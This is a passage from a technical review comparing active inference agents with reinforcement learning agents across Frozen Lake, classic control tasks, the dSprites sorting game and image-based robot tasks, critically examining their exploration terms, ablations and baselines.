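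The benefit also depends on how strong the preferences are. Marković and colleagues got good results across a range of conditions when the log preference for winning was only 0.2 nats higher than for losing. With strong preferences, the agent settled on an arm too early. The Frozen Lake agent's preferences for the Frisbee and the hole differ by 8 nats, so it would explore little on these bandits.

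*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the weakness in fixed environments. The information gained from trying an action again is inversely proportional to the number of tries, while the likely error in the agent's estimate is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. After 100 tries, the information gain is about 1% of what it was after the first, but the likely error is still about 10% of what it was. An agent that gets unluckily low rewards from the best action can therefore stop trying it before it has enough data to reject it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments an agent that gives information gain a fixed weight has a constant chance of abandoning the best action. Taking the square root of the information gain solves this problem, but even then, with a fixed reward, the agent's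 guarantee is no better than that of an established Bayesian RL method.

### Exploring without preferences

Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston also removed the active inference agent's preferences and had it learn what it would observe on each square. In 15 simulations, the agent first visited unexplored squares without retracing its steps, then kept taking new routes in later episodes. They call this true exploration, as distinct from random movement.

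Their comparison of rewards includes a case in which nothing has any value. The Q-learning agent went in a loop for all 15 moves. The Bayesian RL agent reached the Frisbee in 39.94% of episodes and made 9.17 moves on average. The researchers suggest this is a form of information-seeking, but a simple calculation gives almost the same results for an agent that chooses every move at random on this grid (39.4% and 9.2 moves). The Bayesian RL agent was therefore probably choosing at random among actions it valued equally. The active inference agent did only slightly better, at 44.00% and 8.67 moves, but this version already knew the lake and had only the layout left to discover.

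The researchers argue that RL cannot motivate exploration for its own sake, because its aim is to maximise reward. They regard the exploration bonuses that RL researchers add as heuristics that do not follow from that aim. The disagreement is again about what counts as RL, not about what an agent with such a bonus can do.

### Preferences learned from experience

The researchers emphasize another difference more: an active inference agent can learn what to prefer. Instead of fixing the preference distribution, they had the agent keep a count for each kind of outcome and add to it whenever it observed that outcome. The agent comes to prefer what it has observed most often.

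Frozen Lake has three possible outcomes: the Frisbee, the hole and an ordinary square. The agent keeps a count of each outcome at each time step, starting at 1. Suppose each observation adds 1 and the agent's preferences are proportional to the counts. If it falls into the hole on its third move in the first episode, its preference for the hole at that step becomes 0.5, against 0.25 for each alternative. Each further fall at that step strengthens this preference, which reaches 0.75 after five falls in total.

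In the simulations, agents that first ran into the hole learned to seek it, and agents that first ran into the Frisbee learned to seek that. When the agent had to learn both its preferences and what it would observe on each square, it began by exploring, because every square offered information. After five episodes it went straight to the hole. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston count this as success because they judge an active inference agent by whether it can maintain consistent behaviour. They acknowledge that "ulterior motives" would be undesirable in an agent meant to maximise a given reward.

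This is a serious hazard for anyone who wants the agent to do something useful. The update depends on how often something happened, not on whether it was good, so an accident in the first few episodes can determine the agent's goal. The agent also cannot notice the mistake, because it is doing well by its own preferences. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from training that rewarded the right one, because here the training contains no right goal to learn.

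The same problem appeared in a richer environment. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, trained a world model from images, froze it, and then let the agent learn preferences over states or rewards. On a larger frozen lake that never changed, agents learning preferences over states settled into a small part of the map. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps, but became repetitive again when it changed at every step. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, because the walls were easy to predict and often in view, which was all the learning rule required. Agents that started next to a wall stayed there.

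Learned preferences are also not specific to active inference. In this follow-up, Sajid and colleagues write that adding the mechanism to Bayesian RL agents such as Dreamer would be straightforward. There is a theoretical reason to combine it with exploration by information gain. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that their corrected form of information gain has an advantage when goals depend on the data the agent has collected, as they do here. An exploration bonus designed for one goal may leave the agent badly informed about a goal that emerges later, whereas information gain about the environment does not depend on the goal. The proof shows an advantage only over bonuses tied to a goal, not over the methods RL theorists already have for exploring without reference to the reward.

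In the Frozen Lake experiments with a moving goal, the researchers chose the preference values 4 and −4 themselves, although *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) claims that a preference model inside the agent's generative model avoids a separate layer of reward design. The choice of preferences can also affect what an agent learns. In the grid-world experiments of *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. Learning preferences from experience removes the work of choosing them, but Sajid and colleagues warn in the follow-up that it also removes the designer's "only clear communication channel" for controlling the agent. They advise against the method for autonomous vehicles unless people first supervise the agent until its preferences are precise.

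## CartPole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander: early deep active inference agents

The Frozen Lake agent used a hand-written model with 18 hidden states. This approach fails on larger problems because a standard active inference agent scores every plan, and four possible moves give more than a billion plans of 15 moves. In 2018 and 2019, researchers began replacing the tables in these agents with neural networks, as RL researchers had already done for Q-learning. *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients* (Millidge, 2019) compared such an agent with RL agents on three control tasks. The active inference agent matched or beat Q-learning and actor-critic on all three, but its information gain had almost no effect on the scores.

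### Bootstrapping expected free energy

Millidge's full design has four neural networks. One infers the hidden state from observations, but it was unnecessary here because all three tasks reveal the full state. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A value network estimates the total EFE that will follow an action, and a policy network gives each action a probability.

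The value network saves the agent from simulating whole futures. After each move, the agent calculates a target for the network:

$$\hat{G}(s_t,a_t) = -r_{t+1} - IG_{t+1} + G_\phi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward, which Millidge uses as the log preference, *IG* is the information gain, and $G_\phi$ is the network's own estimate of the total from all later steps. Training moves the estimate for the current step towards the target. RL researchers call this bootstrapping, because the network learns from its own estimates of later steps. A deep Q-network learns the same way, but from reward alone. Millidge also adopted two techniques that keep deep Q-networks stable. The network trains on stored moves in random order, and an older copy of the value network calculates the targets.

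The information gain in this agent is cruder than the term in the EFE formula. The agent measures it after observing the next state, as the gap between that state and the one its transition model predicted. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for prediction errors, a form of curiosity that RL researchers had already used.

The estimated EFEs then define a target policy *p*(*a* | *s*), in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−*G*). The policy network, *Q*(*a* | *s*), learns to match it by minimising

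$$D_{KL}\left[Q(a\mid s)\,\|\,p(a\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[G(s,a)\right] - H\left[Q(a\mid s)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The entropy term *H* makes the agent seek a low EFE while acting as randomly as it can. If the value network estimates that pushing a cart left will earn 1 more unit of reward than pushing it right, and that both actions will provide the same amount of information, the target policy pushes left 73.1% of the time. Without the entropy term, the best policy would push left every time, even if the estimate were unreliable.

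### Three control tasks

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns 1 point for each step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-jointed pendulum and loses 1 point for each step until the arm is above the horizontal, which random actions rarely achieve. In Lunar Lander, it fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The agent earns 100 points for landing and 10 for each leg on the ground, and loses 0.3 for each step it uses an engine.

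Millidge compared active inference, Q-learning and actor-critic agents, giving each of their networks 100 hidden units and the same training settings. Each agent learned from scratch in 20 runs of 15,000 episodes. The Q-learning agent chose its actions with a softmax over its value estimates, so it also explored at random.

On CartPole, the active inference agent's mean score reached the maximum of 500. The actor-critic agent finished lower and the Q-learning agent lower still. These means are misleading. Most runs of every agent reached the maximum but a few collapsed to almost zero, so the mean mostly measures how many runs avoided collapse. A collapsed policy puts all its probability on one action, and the pole falls immediately. Even the active inference agent's score swung between the maximum and almost zero within a run, but it kept recovering.

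The active inference agent also did best on Acrobot. On Lunar Lander, it scored about the same as Q-learning and actor-critic, but all three scored lower than a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly according to each episode's total reward. Millidge reports the results for these two tasks as learning curves, without final scores. He suggests that the policy gradient agent did better because its reward totals were unbiased, whereas the other agents relied on bootstrapped estimates. This would explain why those three did about equally well, but he did not test it or describe how he set up the policy gradient agent.

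In his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) presents the comparison again with 200 hidden units per network and reaches the same conclusions. He gives the number of seeds as 20 in the text but five under the graphs. In one caption, he writes that policy gradients won on Lunar Lander "for unclear reasons".

### The entropy term and the information term

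Millidge then removed parts of the active inference agent to see which mattered. Without the entropy term, its mean score on CartPole fell to about the level of the actor-critic agent. Removing the information gain barely changed its score on any of the three tasks. The text and the caption are inconsistent about whether the first ablation also removed the information gain, but this matters little if the information gain had almost no effect.

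Millidge offers three explanations for the weak effect of information gain. The tasks were simple enough to solve with random exploration, and the bootstrapped estimates may have been too unstable for a small extra term to matter. The transition model also learned quickly, so its prediction errors and the bonus based on them fell far below the reward of 1 per step long before the policy settled. The agent needed more computation than an actor-critic agent because it had to train the transition model, which brought no clear benefit.

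These ablations are direct evidence for the weak relabelling claim. Without the information gain, the agent is an actor-critic agent with an entropy bonus, and it performs as well as the full agent. RL researchers had already studied such bonuses in maximum-entropy RL, including the well-known soft actor-critic (Haarnoja et al., 2018). Millidge acknowledges the parallel and argues that the entropy term follows naturally from active inference rather than being added to it. But the CartPole result shows an advantage only over RL agents that lacked the term. A comparison with soft actor-critic would have been a better test of whether active inference added anything.

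### Planning with a learned model

Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, replaced the policy network with a planner. Their agent learns a transition model and uses the cross-entropy method to search for good plans. It draws 1,000 random plans of 12 steps, scores them, keeps the best 100, and draws new plans similar to those. After ten rounds, it carries out the first action, then plans again after the next observation.

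The transition model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The agent can therefore estimate how much information about the model's parameters it would gain by following a plan. Using information gain avoids a weakness of prediction-error bonuses, which can keep an agent watching television static because the agent never learns to predict it. Information gain disappears when the agent can learn nothing more from the static.

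Tschantz and colleagues tested exploration and reward-seeking separately, using Mountain Car for exploration. In this task, an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb the other. The active inference agent covered more of the possible positions and speeds than a reward-only agent with the same planner, with or without random noise added to the reward-only agent's actions.

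The widely noted result came from the reward-seeking tests, where the agent performed well on an inverted pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot in under 100 epochs. Tschantz and colleagues claim that it needed about a tenth as much experience as DDPG, a model-free actor-critic method for continuous actions, which they ran for 1,500 epochs. They averaged the results over five seeds.

For these runs, however, they switched off the information gain and the uncertainty about the weights, because the rewards alone were enough to guide learning. They also scored plans by predicted reward. The agent that achieved the tenfold gain was therefore an ordinary model-based RL agent, and the gain is evidence for learning a model and planning with it.

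### The free energy of the expected future

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* tested reward and information gain together in an agent that uses an ensemble, a group of transition models trained on different samples of its experience. The agent estimates information gain as the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For a coin toss, if one model gives heads a probability of 1 and another gives tails a probability of 1, their average is even odds and the estimated gain is 0.693 nats. If both models give even odds, the toss is just as unpredictable, but the estimated gain is zero because the models agree.

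The agent scores plans by a quantity called the free energy of the expected future:

$$\tilde{F}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\left[q(o\mid s,\theta,\pi)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)\right]\right] - IG$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. This equals the EFE minus the ambiguity. With exact beliefs, only the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes remains, so the agent has no reason to avoid noisy observations. As the paper points out, several probabilistic versions of RL have much the same objective. In these experiments the change made no difference to the ranking of plans, because the reward model assumed a fixed amount of noise and the ambiguity was therefore the same for every plan.

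The agent's preference distribution was a bell curve centred on the highest possible reward. The table shows its performance on five tasks, with five seeds for each except Ant Maze, which had four.

| Task | Reward | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Only at the goal | Same agent without information gain; same agent seeking high predicted variance | Best possible score after one episode; on average, the others failed to explore well |
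| Cup Catch | Only for catching the ball | The same two agents | No clear difference; all learned in about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running | At every step | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially better |
| Half Cheetah, flipping | At every step | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially better |
| Ant Maze | None | Random actions | Covered substantially more of the maze |

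Mountain Car gives the best evidence that information gain can help, because the agents shared a model and a planner. A car that moves at random rarely reaches the goal, so an agent that considers only reward has little to learn from. In Cup Catch, random movements catch the ball often enough for such an agent to learn, and information gain made no clear difference. This contrast fits Millidge's explanation of his ablation, but it does not distinguish active inference from RL with an exploration bonus.

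### The missing model-based baseline

The Half Cheetah comparison has the same problem as the tenfold claim, because soft actor-critic is model-free. The appendix to *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* describes recent model-based RL as "vastly exceeding the sample efficiency of model-free methods". In his thesis, Millidge explains this gap by noting that an agent can learn from errors in many dimensions of its next-state prediction, whereas a reward is a single number. He adds that model-based planners had already achieved leading results on RL and robotics tasks with far fewer interactions than model-free agents needed.

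Neither paper compares its agent with any published model-based RL agent. A fair baseline was available in the RL agent that Chua and colleagues published in 2018, which combined an ensemble of transition models with planning by the cross-entropy method. Any good model-based method would most likely have shown a similar gain, but these experiments do not measure how similar. The 2019 paper makes a related concession about its own approach, that viewing model-based RL through active inference "by itself offers little practical benefit".

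The agent in *Scaling active inference* needed less experience but more computation. Its planner simulated at least 120,000 steps to choose each action (1,000 plans of 12 steps in each of ten rounds), while DDPG chooses an action with one pass through its policy network. This tradeoff can be worthwhile for a real robot, but much less so in a fast simulator.

### JAXbounce

These papers are now mainly of historical interest, because their RL baselines predate DreamerV3 and later active inference work moved on to agents that learn from images. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) returns to continuous control with a game similar to Pong, in which the agent slides a bat sideways to meet a falling ball. In the hardest of three scenarios, the ball falls at an angle and at an unknown speed. Kaul and colleagues tested each scenario under eight noise levels, with more than 10,000 simulations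 in all.

Kaul and colleagues did not include an RL agent. They argue that existing continuous-control benchmarks suit RL but do not directly test planning under uncertainty or behaviour based on preferences. Their only baseline is a simple controller that calculates where the ball will land and steers the bat there. It forms its beliefs the same way as the main active inference agent but acts only on its best estimate. They report that the controller missed more often as noise increased, while the active inference agent coped better if it considered enough plans and looked far enough ahead. An RL planner that took the same uncertainty into account might have done equally well.

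The JAXbounce benchmark is less of an advance in scale than its developers suggest. They describe earlier continuous active inference agents as proofs of concept in very few dimensions, but the hopping robot of 2019 had a 15-dimensional state and three action dimensions. JAXbounce also has a 15-dimensional state, though part of it describes fixed geometry, and it has only one action dimension. Its agents are given the rules of motion in advance, whereas the 2019 agent had to learn them. Planning still takes a lot of computation, at about 4.5 million passes through the model in each trial.

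As in the tenfold comparison, the main experiments leave out information gain, here because the agent already knows how the game works. Without it, the agent maximises an expected reward, which is its log preference for contact between bat and ball. Kaul and colleagues restore information gain in one demonstration, where an unknown amount of friction slows the bat. The agent's estimate of the friction starts at 0.25 and approaches the true value of 0.35. They take this as evidence of a drive to learn, but they did not run the agent without information gain. Every movement of the bat reveals something about the friction, so an agent that was only trying to catch the ball might have learned it just as well.

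## The dSprites task: agents that explore and agents that stop exploring

The agents in the control tasks received the state of the world as a short list of numbers, but an agent that receives images must learn a set of hidden states before it can estimate how much an action will reveal about them. Two groups built such agents for the same simple task. In one study, agents that minimised EFE explored more than a reward maximiser and collected about as much reward. In the other, the agent that minimised EFE stopped exploring and repeated a single action.

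### Sorting shapes

dSprites is a collection of small images, each showing one square, ellipse or heart. Researchers made it to study how neural networks represent images. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, turned it into a game in which the agent moves the shape up, down, left or right. The agent receives a reward when the shape crosses the bottom border, and the amount depends on the shape and where it crosses. Squares belong in the left corner, and ellipses and hearts in the right. The reward is 0 in the middle of the border, rises towards the correct corner and becomes a penalty towards the wrong one.

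*Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) used the same game with a time limit. An agent that has not crossed the border after 50 moves loses 1 point and starts again with a new shape. Its random agents ended with about −7,000 points after 500,000 moves. Random crossings average zero reward, so there must have been about 7,000 timeouts, which took up 350,000 moves. Each crossing takes at most 50 moves, so the shape must have crossed the border at least 3,000 times in the other 150,000. An agent can therefore find the rewards by moving at random, and has little need for curiosity.

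### Similar reward, wider exploration

Fountas and colleagues' agent has four neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a belief about ten hidden variables, and a decoder turns hidden variables back into an image. A transition network predicts the next hidden state after an action. The fourth, which they call the habitual network, learns to copy the planner's choices so that the agent can act quickly in familiar situations.

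The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search to grow a tree of simulated futures from the agent's current belief. In each round, it follows branches that have had a low EFE so far, with a bonus for actions that the habitual network favours and the search has rarely tried. At the end of a branch, the transition network predicts a new state, and the planner adds the EFE of that step to the totals of all the steps leading there. It stops when one action is clearly ahead or after 300 rounds, then picks an action with a probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

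The agent estimates information gain about the model's parameters by using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Variation in the predictions from one random selection to the next serves the same purpose as disagreement within an ensemble.

Fountas and colleagues compared agents using three versions of EFE with a reward-maximising agent that used the same networks. The first version included information gain about hidden states, the second added information gain about parameters, and the third included only information gain about states and gave reward less weight. All four agents collected similar rewards, but the three active inference agents clearly tended to explore more. They also predicted rewards more accurately. Fountas and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents' hidden variables separated properties such as shape and position more cleanly.

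The agents in this comparison looked only one step ahead, so the result concerns the objective and not the tree search. This makes it a fairly clean test of whether the information terms change behaviour. The agents that explored more earned no more reward, so the result does not show that the change is useful. Fountas and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if the goal is to maximise reward, any benefit over simple reward-seeking agents "is not clear". They present active inference mainly as a model of biological cognition. They did not test an RL agent with an exploration bonus, which might have explored just as widely.

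They also tried the agent in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional environment in which it approaches green objects and avoids red ones. The agent planned routes around obstacles and could keep going for a while when the researchers hid its view at random moments, though it did worse the longer they hid it. However, it learned from data that the researchers had collected with a simple rule, "move in the direction of the greenest pixels", rather than from its own exploration. These results are therefore evidence about its model and planning but not about how well it explores. The researchers did not report results for a reward maximiser in this environment.

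### An agent built up in stages

Champion and colleagues added the parts of a deep active inference agent one at a time to find out which ones make it succeed or fail. They began with an encoder and a decoder, then added a transition network. At both stages the agent moved at random, learned to reproduce the images and earned the −7,000 points described above. Next they added a critic, which learns to estimate total EFE by bootstrapping, like the value network in Millidge's agent. The agent does not search a tree. Finally, they added a policy network.

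They trained the critic on five definitions of EFE. All five include the negative of the reward, and four add a term that compares the transition network's prediction of the next hidden state with the encoder's belief after the next image arrives. They combined each definition with three ways of selecting actions: taking the best action, sampling from a softmax, and taking the best action except for random moves that become rarer over time.

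The hallway robot shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the sign is correct 99% of the time. Before reading it, the robot gives each room a probability of 0.5, and afterwards it gives one room 0.99. This gains it 0.637 nats of information, so a correct EFE should fall by that amount. The middle column shows what each definition adds to EFE instead, calculated here from Champion and colleagues' formulas. The last column shows their result on the sorting task.

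| Term added to the negative reward | Effect of reading the sign on EFE, in nats | Result on the sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the prediction from the new belief (main version) | +1.614 | Failed |
| Entropy of the new belief minus entropy of the prediction | −0.637 | Failed, with a numerical crash |
| Entropy of the prediction minus entropy of the new belief | +0.637 | Failed |
| Divergence of the new belief from the prediction | +0.637 | Failed |
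| None (reward only) | 0 | Solved with two of the three selection methods |

Three of the four information terms penalise information gain when they should reward it, so the robot scores worse for reading the sign. These include the main version, even though it is the one Champion and colleagues derived as a principled estimate. The fourth term rewards information gain, but the calculations of the agent that used it broke down partway through training.

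The reward-only agent solved the task when it chose the action its critic valued most, with or without occasional random moves, but failed when it sampled actions from a softmax. Champion and colleagues suspect that the critic's values were too close together for the softmax to separate them. This is plausible, because rewards in the game differ by at most 2 points. In the later experiments, the entropy of the reward-only agent's softmax stayed above about 1.2 nats, compared with 1.386 nats for four equally likely actions.

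A deep Q-network scored higher than any of these agents, with about 50,000 points in total. The final stage, with the policy network, did much worse. Fourteen of its fifteen variants crashed, and the other, which maximised only reward, scored no better than a random agent.

### How the agent settles on one action

After choosing actions for a while under the main version of EFE, the agent moved the shape down almost every time. Champion and colleagues traced the failure by comparing the networks of the EFE agent and the reward-only agent. Most layers had learned similar things when both agents took the best action. The clearest difference was in the transition networks' uncertainty, which was low for every action in the reward-only agent but low only for moving down in the EFE agent.

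The failure reinforces itself. After each move, the agent receives an image and forms a new belief about the hidden state. If the transition network predicted badly, its prediction is far from the new belief and the EFE is high. The agent therefore prefers actions whose results it already predicts well. Repeating these actions gives the network more examples of them, so its predictions improve and their EFE falls further. The network gets few examples of the other actions and still predicts their results poorly, so the agent keeps avoiding them.

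If an agent is going to repeat one action, the reward makes "down" the best choice. A shape that only moves down always crosses the border, and over many games the gains and losses cancel out because shapes are equally likely to start on the correct side and the wrong side. An agent that only moves left, right or up never crosses the border and loses 1 point at every timeout. To sort the shapes, though, an agent has to move them left and right as well as down.

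Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations, then added a fraction of the information term. Even 1% of it sharply reduced the rewards the agents collected, which confirmed that the term was responsible. The agents had already begun to learn the task, so the damage does not depend on a bad start.

The penalty comes from a mathematical error. True information gain averages over states and observations together, pairing each imagined observation with the states that could have produced it. The main version instead takes the states from the prediction and the observation from what actually happened. In the hallway, it gives both rooms equal weight even after the sign has almost ruled one out. It therefore counts the new belief as a mistake about the other room, and this supposed mistake grows as the robot learns more.

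### Turning the information term down

A later manuscript of *Deconstructing deep active inference* by Champion, Grześ and colleagues, revised for a journal, drops the policy network and keeps only two objectives, the main version of EFE and reward alone. It adds two RL baselines: A2C, an actor-critic method, and PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The EFE agent again failed with every method of selecting actions.

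The reward-only agent now did better than all three RL baselines when it mixed in random moves, whereas in 2023 the deep Q-network had beaten it. Champion and colleagues took the new baselines from a standard software library and used the default settings. Tuning those settings might have changed the ranking, so the experiment is weak evidence that learning hidden states improves on ordinary RL. The evidence that the EFE agent fails is stronger, because that agent differs from the reward-only agent only in the information term.

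Champion and colleagues also tested giving the reward more weight. They first found that large rewards were hard for the critic to learn, even without the information term, so they added layers to the critic. The table shows how the agents performed with the deeper critic.

| Weight on the reward | Reward only | EFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
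| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Champion and colleagues use this to check their code, since the two agents should behave alike when the information term is relatively small. In the 1% test, cutting the information term to 1% is equivalent to giving the reward a weight of 100, which was evidently still too little. A weight of 1,000 almost repairs the agent, but only by making the information term too weak to matter, which leaves an agent close to a reward maximiser.

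### Why the two studies disagree

Neither group ran the other's agent in its own comparison, and the two agents differ in several ways at once.

| | Tree-search agent of 2020 | Critic agent of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about hidden states | Bonus, according to the published formula | Penalty in the main version |
| Information about parameters | Bonus, estimated with dropout | None |
| Image used to score an action | One the model imagines | The one that actually follows |
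| Looking ahead | Tree search, but one step in the comparison with reward | Learned critic |
| Training data | New games played by the current agent | Stored moves, including old ones |

Planning is unlikely to be the main cause, because the 2020 agents explored more even when they looked only one step ahead. Stored training data also seems an unlikely cause. It should slow the collapse by keeping examples of the neglected actions for a time, and the random moves early in training supplied such examples. The sign of the information term is the best explanation, because it predicts both the wider exploration in one study and the collapse in the other.

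But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The only critic agent with the published sign crashed, so Champion and colleagues never saw how a stable agent of their design would behave with a correct information bonus. The crash may mean that the bonus is hard to use with a bootstrapped critic, or only that this version needed different settings.

In 2022, Champion and colleagues found that the 2020 agent's public code reversed the sign of the state-information term, turning the published bonus into a penalty. The term for information about parameters compares two predictions that the code generates in the same way, so it should average out to about zero. The code also removes moves that cancel each other out, such as left followed by right, which requires knowledge of this game. The code for Animal-AI was missing. One of the agent's developers told Champion and colleagues that the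 experiments had used different code. The discrepancies therefore do not refute the 2020 results, but nobody can confirm from the public code that the published information terms caused the wider exploration.

Their own paper also has a discrepancy in the printed formula for the critic's target, which uses the highest EFE among the next actions when an agent that minimises EFE should use the lowest. The journal manuscript repeats the formula. This is probably a misprint, because a reward-only agent that learned from this target would expect to make the worst possible move next, and their reward-only agent learned the task well.

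Champion and colleagues write in the journal manuscript that other definitions of EFE, from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, are likely to work better. Champion and colleagues did not test those definitions on this task, and they say the right formulation for deep active inference is still an open question.

### Exploration by construction

Supporters often say an advantage of active inference is that exploration follows from the objective, without a hand-added bonus. This is true of the EFE formula when the agent's probabilities are consistent with one another, because expected information gain is then never negative. An agent built from neural networks only approximates those probabilities, and separate networks can produce inconsistent approximations.

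Champion and colleagues demonstrated the problem without neural networks, using small tables of probabilities. When the agent's prediction and its belief after an observation came from the same starting belief, the information term shrank as the observations became less informative, as it should. When the two came from different starting beliefs, the term could become negative. For example, suppose the robot predicts even odds for the two rooms, but calculates its later belief from a starting belief of 0.99 for the left room. Reading a blank sign teaches the robot nothing, but the formula gives an information gain of −1.614 nats. The robot could raise this to zero without learning anything about the building, by steering towards states where the two starting beliefs agree.

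Whether an active inference agent explores therefore depends on how its designers estimate information gain, just as an RL agent's exploration depends on how its designers define the bonus. A term called "epistemic value" can still have the wrong sign, and an agent with a working term may still explore where exploring does harm. Designers can check the term's sign before training by testing the estimator on a case with a known answer, such as the hallway example. Three of the four information terms tested in 2023 would have failed this check.

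## Image-based agents that combine active inference with reinforcement learning methods

Later designers of image-based active inference agents started from a successful RL agent, such as Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3. They kept most of its components and changed how goals or uncertainty enter the objective. This makes comparisons fairer, because the agents can share networks and training procedures. It also means that less of each agent is specific to active inference, and several have no information gain term.

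### Giving the goal as an image

Most of the earlier deep agents used the environment's reward as their log preference. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt's *Contrastive Active Inference* (2021) instead gave its agent an image of the goal, such as a robot arm touching a target, and no reward.

Mazzaglia and colleagues explain why it works badly to predict the image that will follow each plan and compare it with the goal image pixel by pixel. Generating images takes a large network and a lot of computation, and the network may use its capacity on details that don't matter. Pixel similarity is also a poor measure of progress. If the goal is behind a door, the closed door looks nothing like the goal image, although the agent only has to open it. In the robot arm task, different arm positions produce similar images because a static background fills most of every image. A completely different arm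 position scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the goal position scored 1.00.

The contrastive agent avoids generating images. It has a network, *f*(*o*, *s*), that scores how well an image fits a hidden state. In training, the network compares each state with the image that belongs to it and with images from other moments and episodes, and learns to give the right image the highest score. To choose actions, the agent imagines future states and minimises

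$$G_{NCE} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[f(\tilde{o},s) - \ln\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(o_j,s)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[H[q(a\mid s)]\right]$$

where õ is the goal image, the $o_j$ are *K* other images and *H* is the entropy of the agent's actions. The agent therefore looks for states that fit the goal image better than they fit other images. If the goal image scores 2 and all the others score 0, the bracket equals 2. If every image scores 2, it equals 0, because the state fits everything equally well.

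This formula does not reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. The usual EFE averages over the observations the agent predicts, but this version averages over the preferred image, which removes the information gain about hidden states. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that an agent that has never come across the goal may settle for the most similar state it knows, so they suggest adding a separate method of exploration.

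### Four agents with the same machinery

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared four agents with similar networks and the same training procedure. Two learned from a hand-designed reward and two from a goal image. Within each pair, one agent reconstructed images and the other used the contrastive method. The researchers tested the agents on small grids, on a two-jointed robot arm that has to put its tip inside a target, and on the same arm with a video playing in the background.

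| Agent | Learns from | 8 × 8 grid | Robot arm | Arm with video background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Reward | Learned quickly | Succeeded | Failed |
| Contrastive Dreamer | Reward | Learned quickly | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Active inference with reconstruction | Goal image | Mostly scored below 0.4 out of 1 | Failed in every run | Failed |
| Contrastive active inference | Goal image | Reached the goal about twice as consistently as with reconstruction | Succeeded, and learned fastest | Succeeded |

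Contrastive Dreamer can also ignore a distracting background, so this ability comes from the contrastive method, not from active inference. Dreamer failed because its model used its capacity to reconstruct the video. Unlike the reward-based agents, the contrastive active inference agent had to recognise its goal from an image. The image showed the arm against the original plain blue background, and the agent still recognised the goal when a video was playing.

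Its fast learning on the robot arm probably reflects more frequent useful feedback. The reward is zero unless the tip is in the target, whereas the contrastive score rises as the arm gets closer to the goal position. RL researchers get a similar effect by designing a denser reward. On the grid, a reward-based agent also gets no reward until it reaches the goal, but both versions of Dreamer did at least as well there.

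The baselines do not include an RL agent that also learns from a goal image, although such agents already existed. Mazzaglia and colleagues cite one, DISCERN, which maximises the mutual information between its behaviour and the goal. The results therefore show that a goal image can replace a hand-designed reward on these tasks, but not that active inference uses the image better than RL does.

The contrastive network needed 13.8 times fewer operations than the reconstruction network, and the contrastive agents trained in 16% less time than Dreamer. Active inference with reconstruction took more than three times as long as Dreamer because it also had to generate images during planning.

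### Learning preferences from demonstrations

A single goal image does not show a robot how to reach the goal, and for many tasks the only reward comes at the end. In 2025, Nguyen, Yang, Buckley and Ororbia presented R-AIF at a robotics conference. R-AIF is an actor-critic agent for such tasks that learns its preferences and works from camera images, and they compared it mainly with DreamerV3. *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach for robots that learn from only five demonstrations. The new agent is called MYOE, short for "master your own expertise".

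MYOE's world model predicts two sequences. One is what will happen if the agent takes certain actions, and the other is what would happen in a successful attempt. The agent learns the second sequence from the demonstrations and from its own successes. Because there may be several good ways to do a task, the model combines several predicted sequences according to the goal, which can include a verbal instruction or an image. The actor receives the preferred state as an input, and the critic learns from the reward

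$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

where $r^o$ is the reward predicted for the agent's own sequence, $r^p$ is the reward predicted for the preferred one, and *H* is the entropy of the next predicted state. The difference $r^p - r^o$ is the preference regret.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that this regret term guides the agent towards the preferred sequence without making it copy poor demonstrations, but the formula gives less guidance than that. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. If the preferred sequence succeeds, the agent gets 1 for succeeding and −1 for failing. If the preferred sequence fails, the agent gets 2 for succeeding and 0 for failing. The gap between success and failure is 2 in both cases, compared with 1 without the regret term. In the model as written, the preferred sequence does not depend on the actions the agent imagines, so within an imagined sequence the regret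 term has much the same effect as doubling the reward. The preferences may matter more as an input to the actor.

Nguyen and colleagues relate the entropy term to EFE, but it is not information gain either. Like a prediction-error bonus, it would draw a robot to television static, but its weight α of about 0.0003 keeps the term small.

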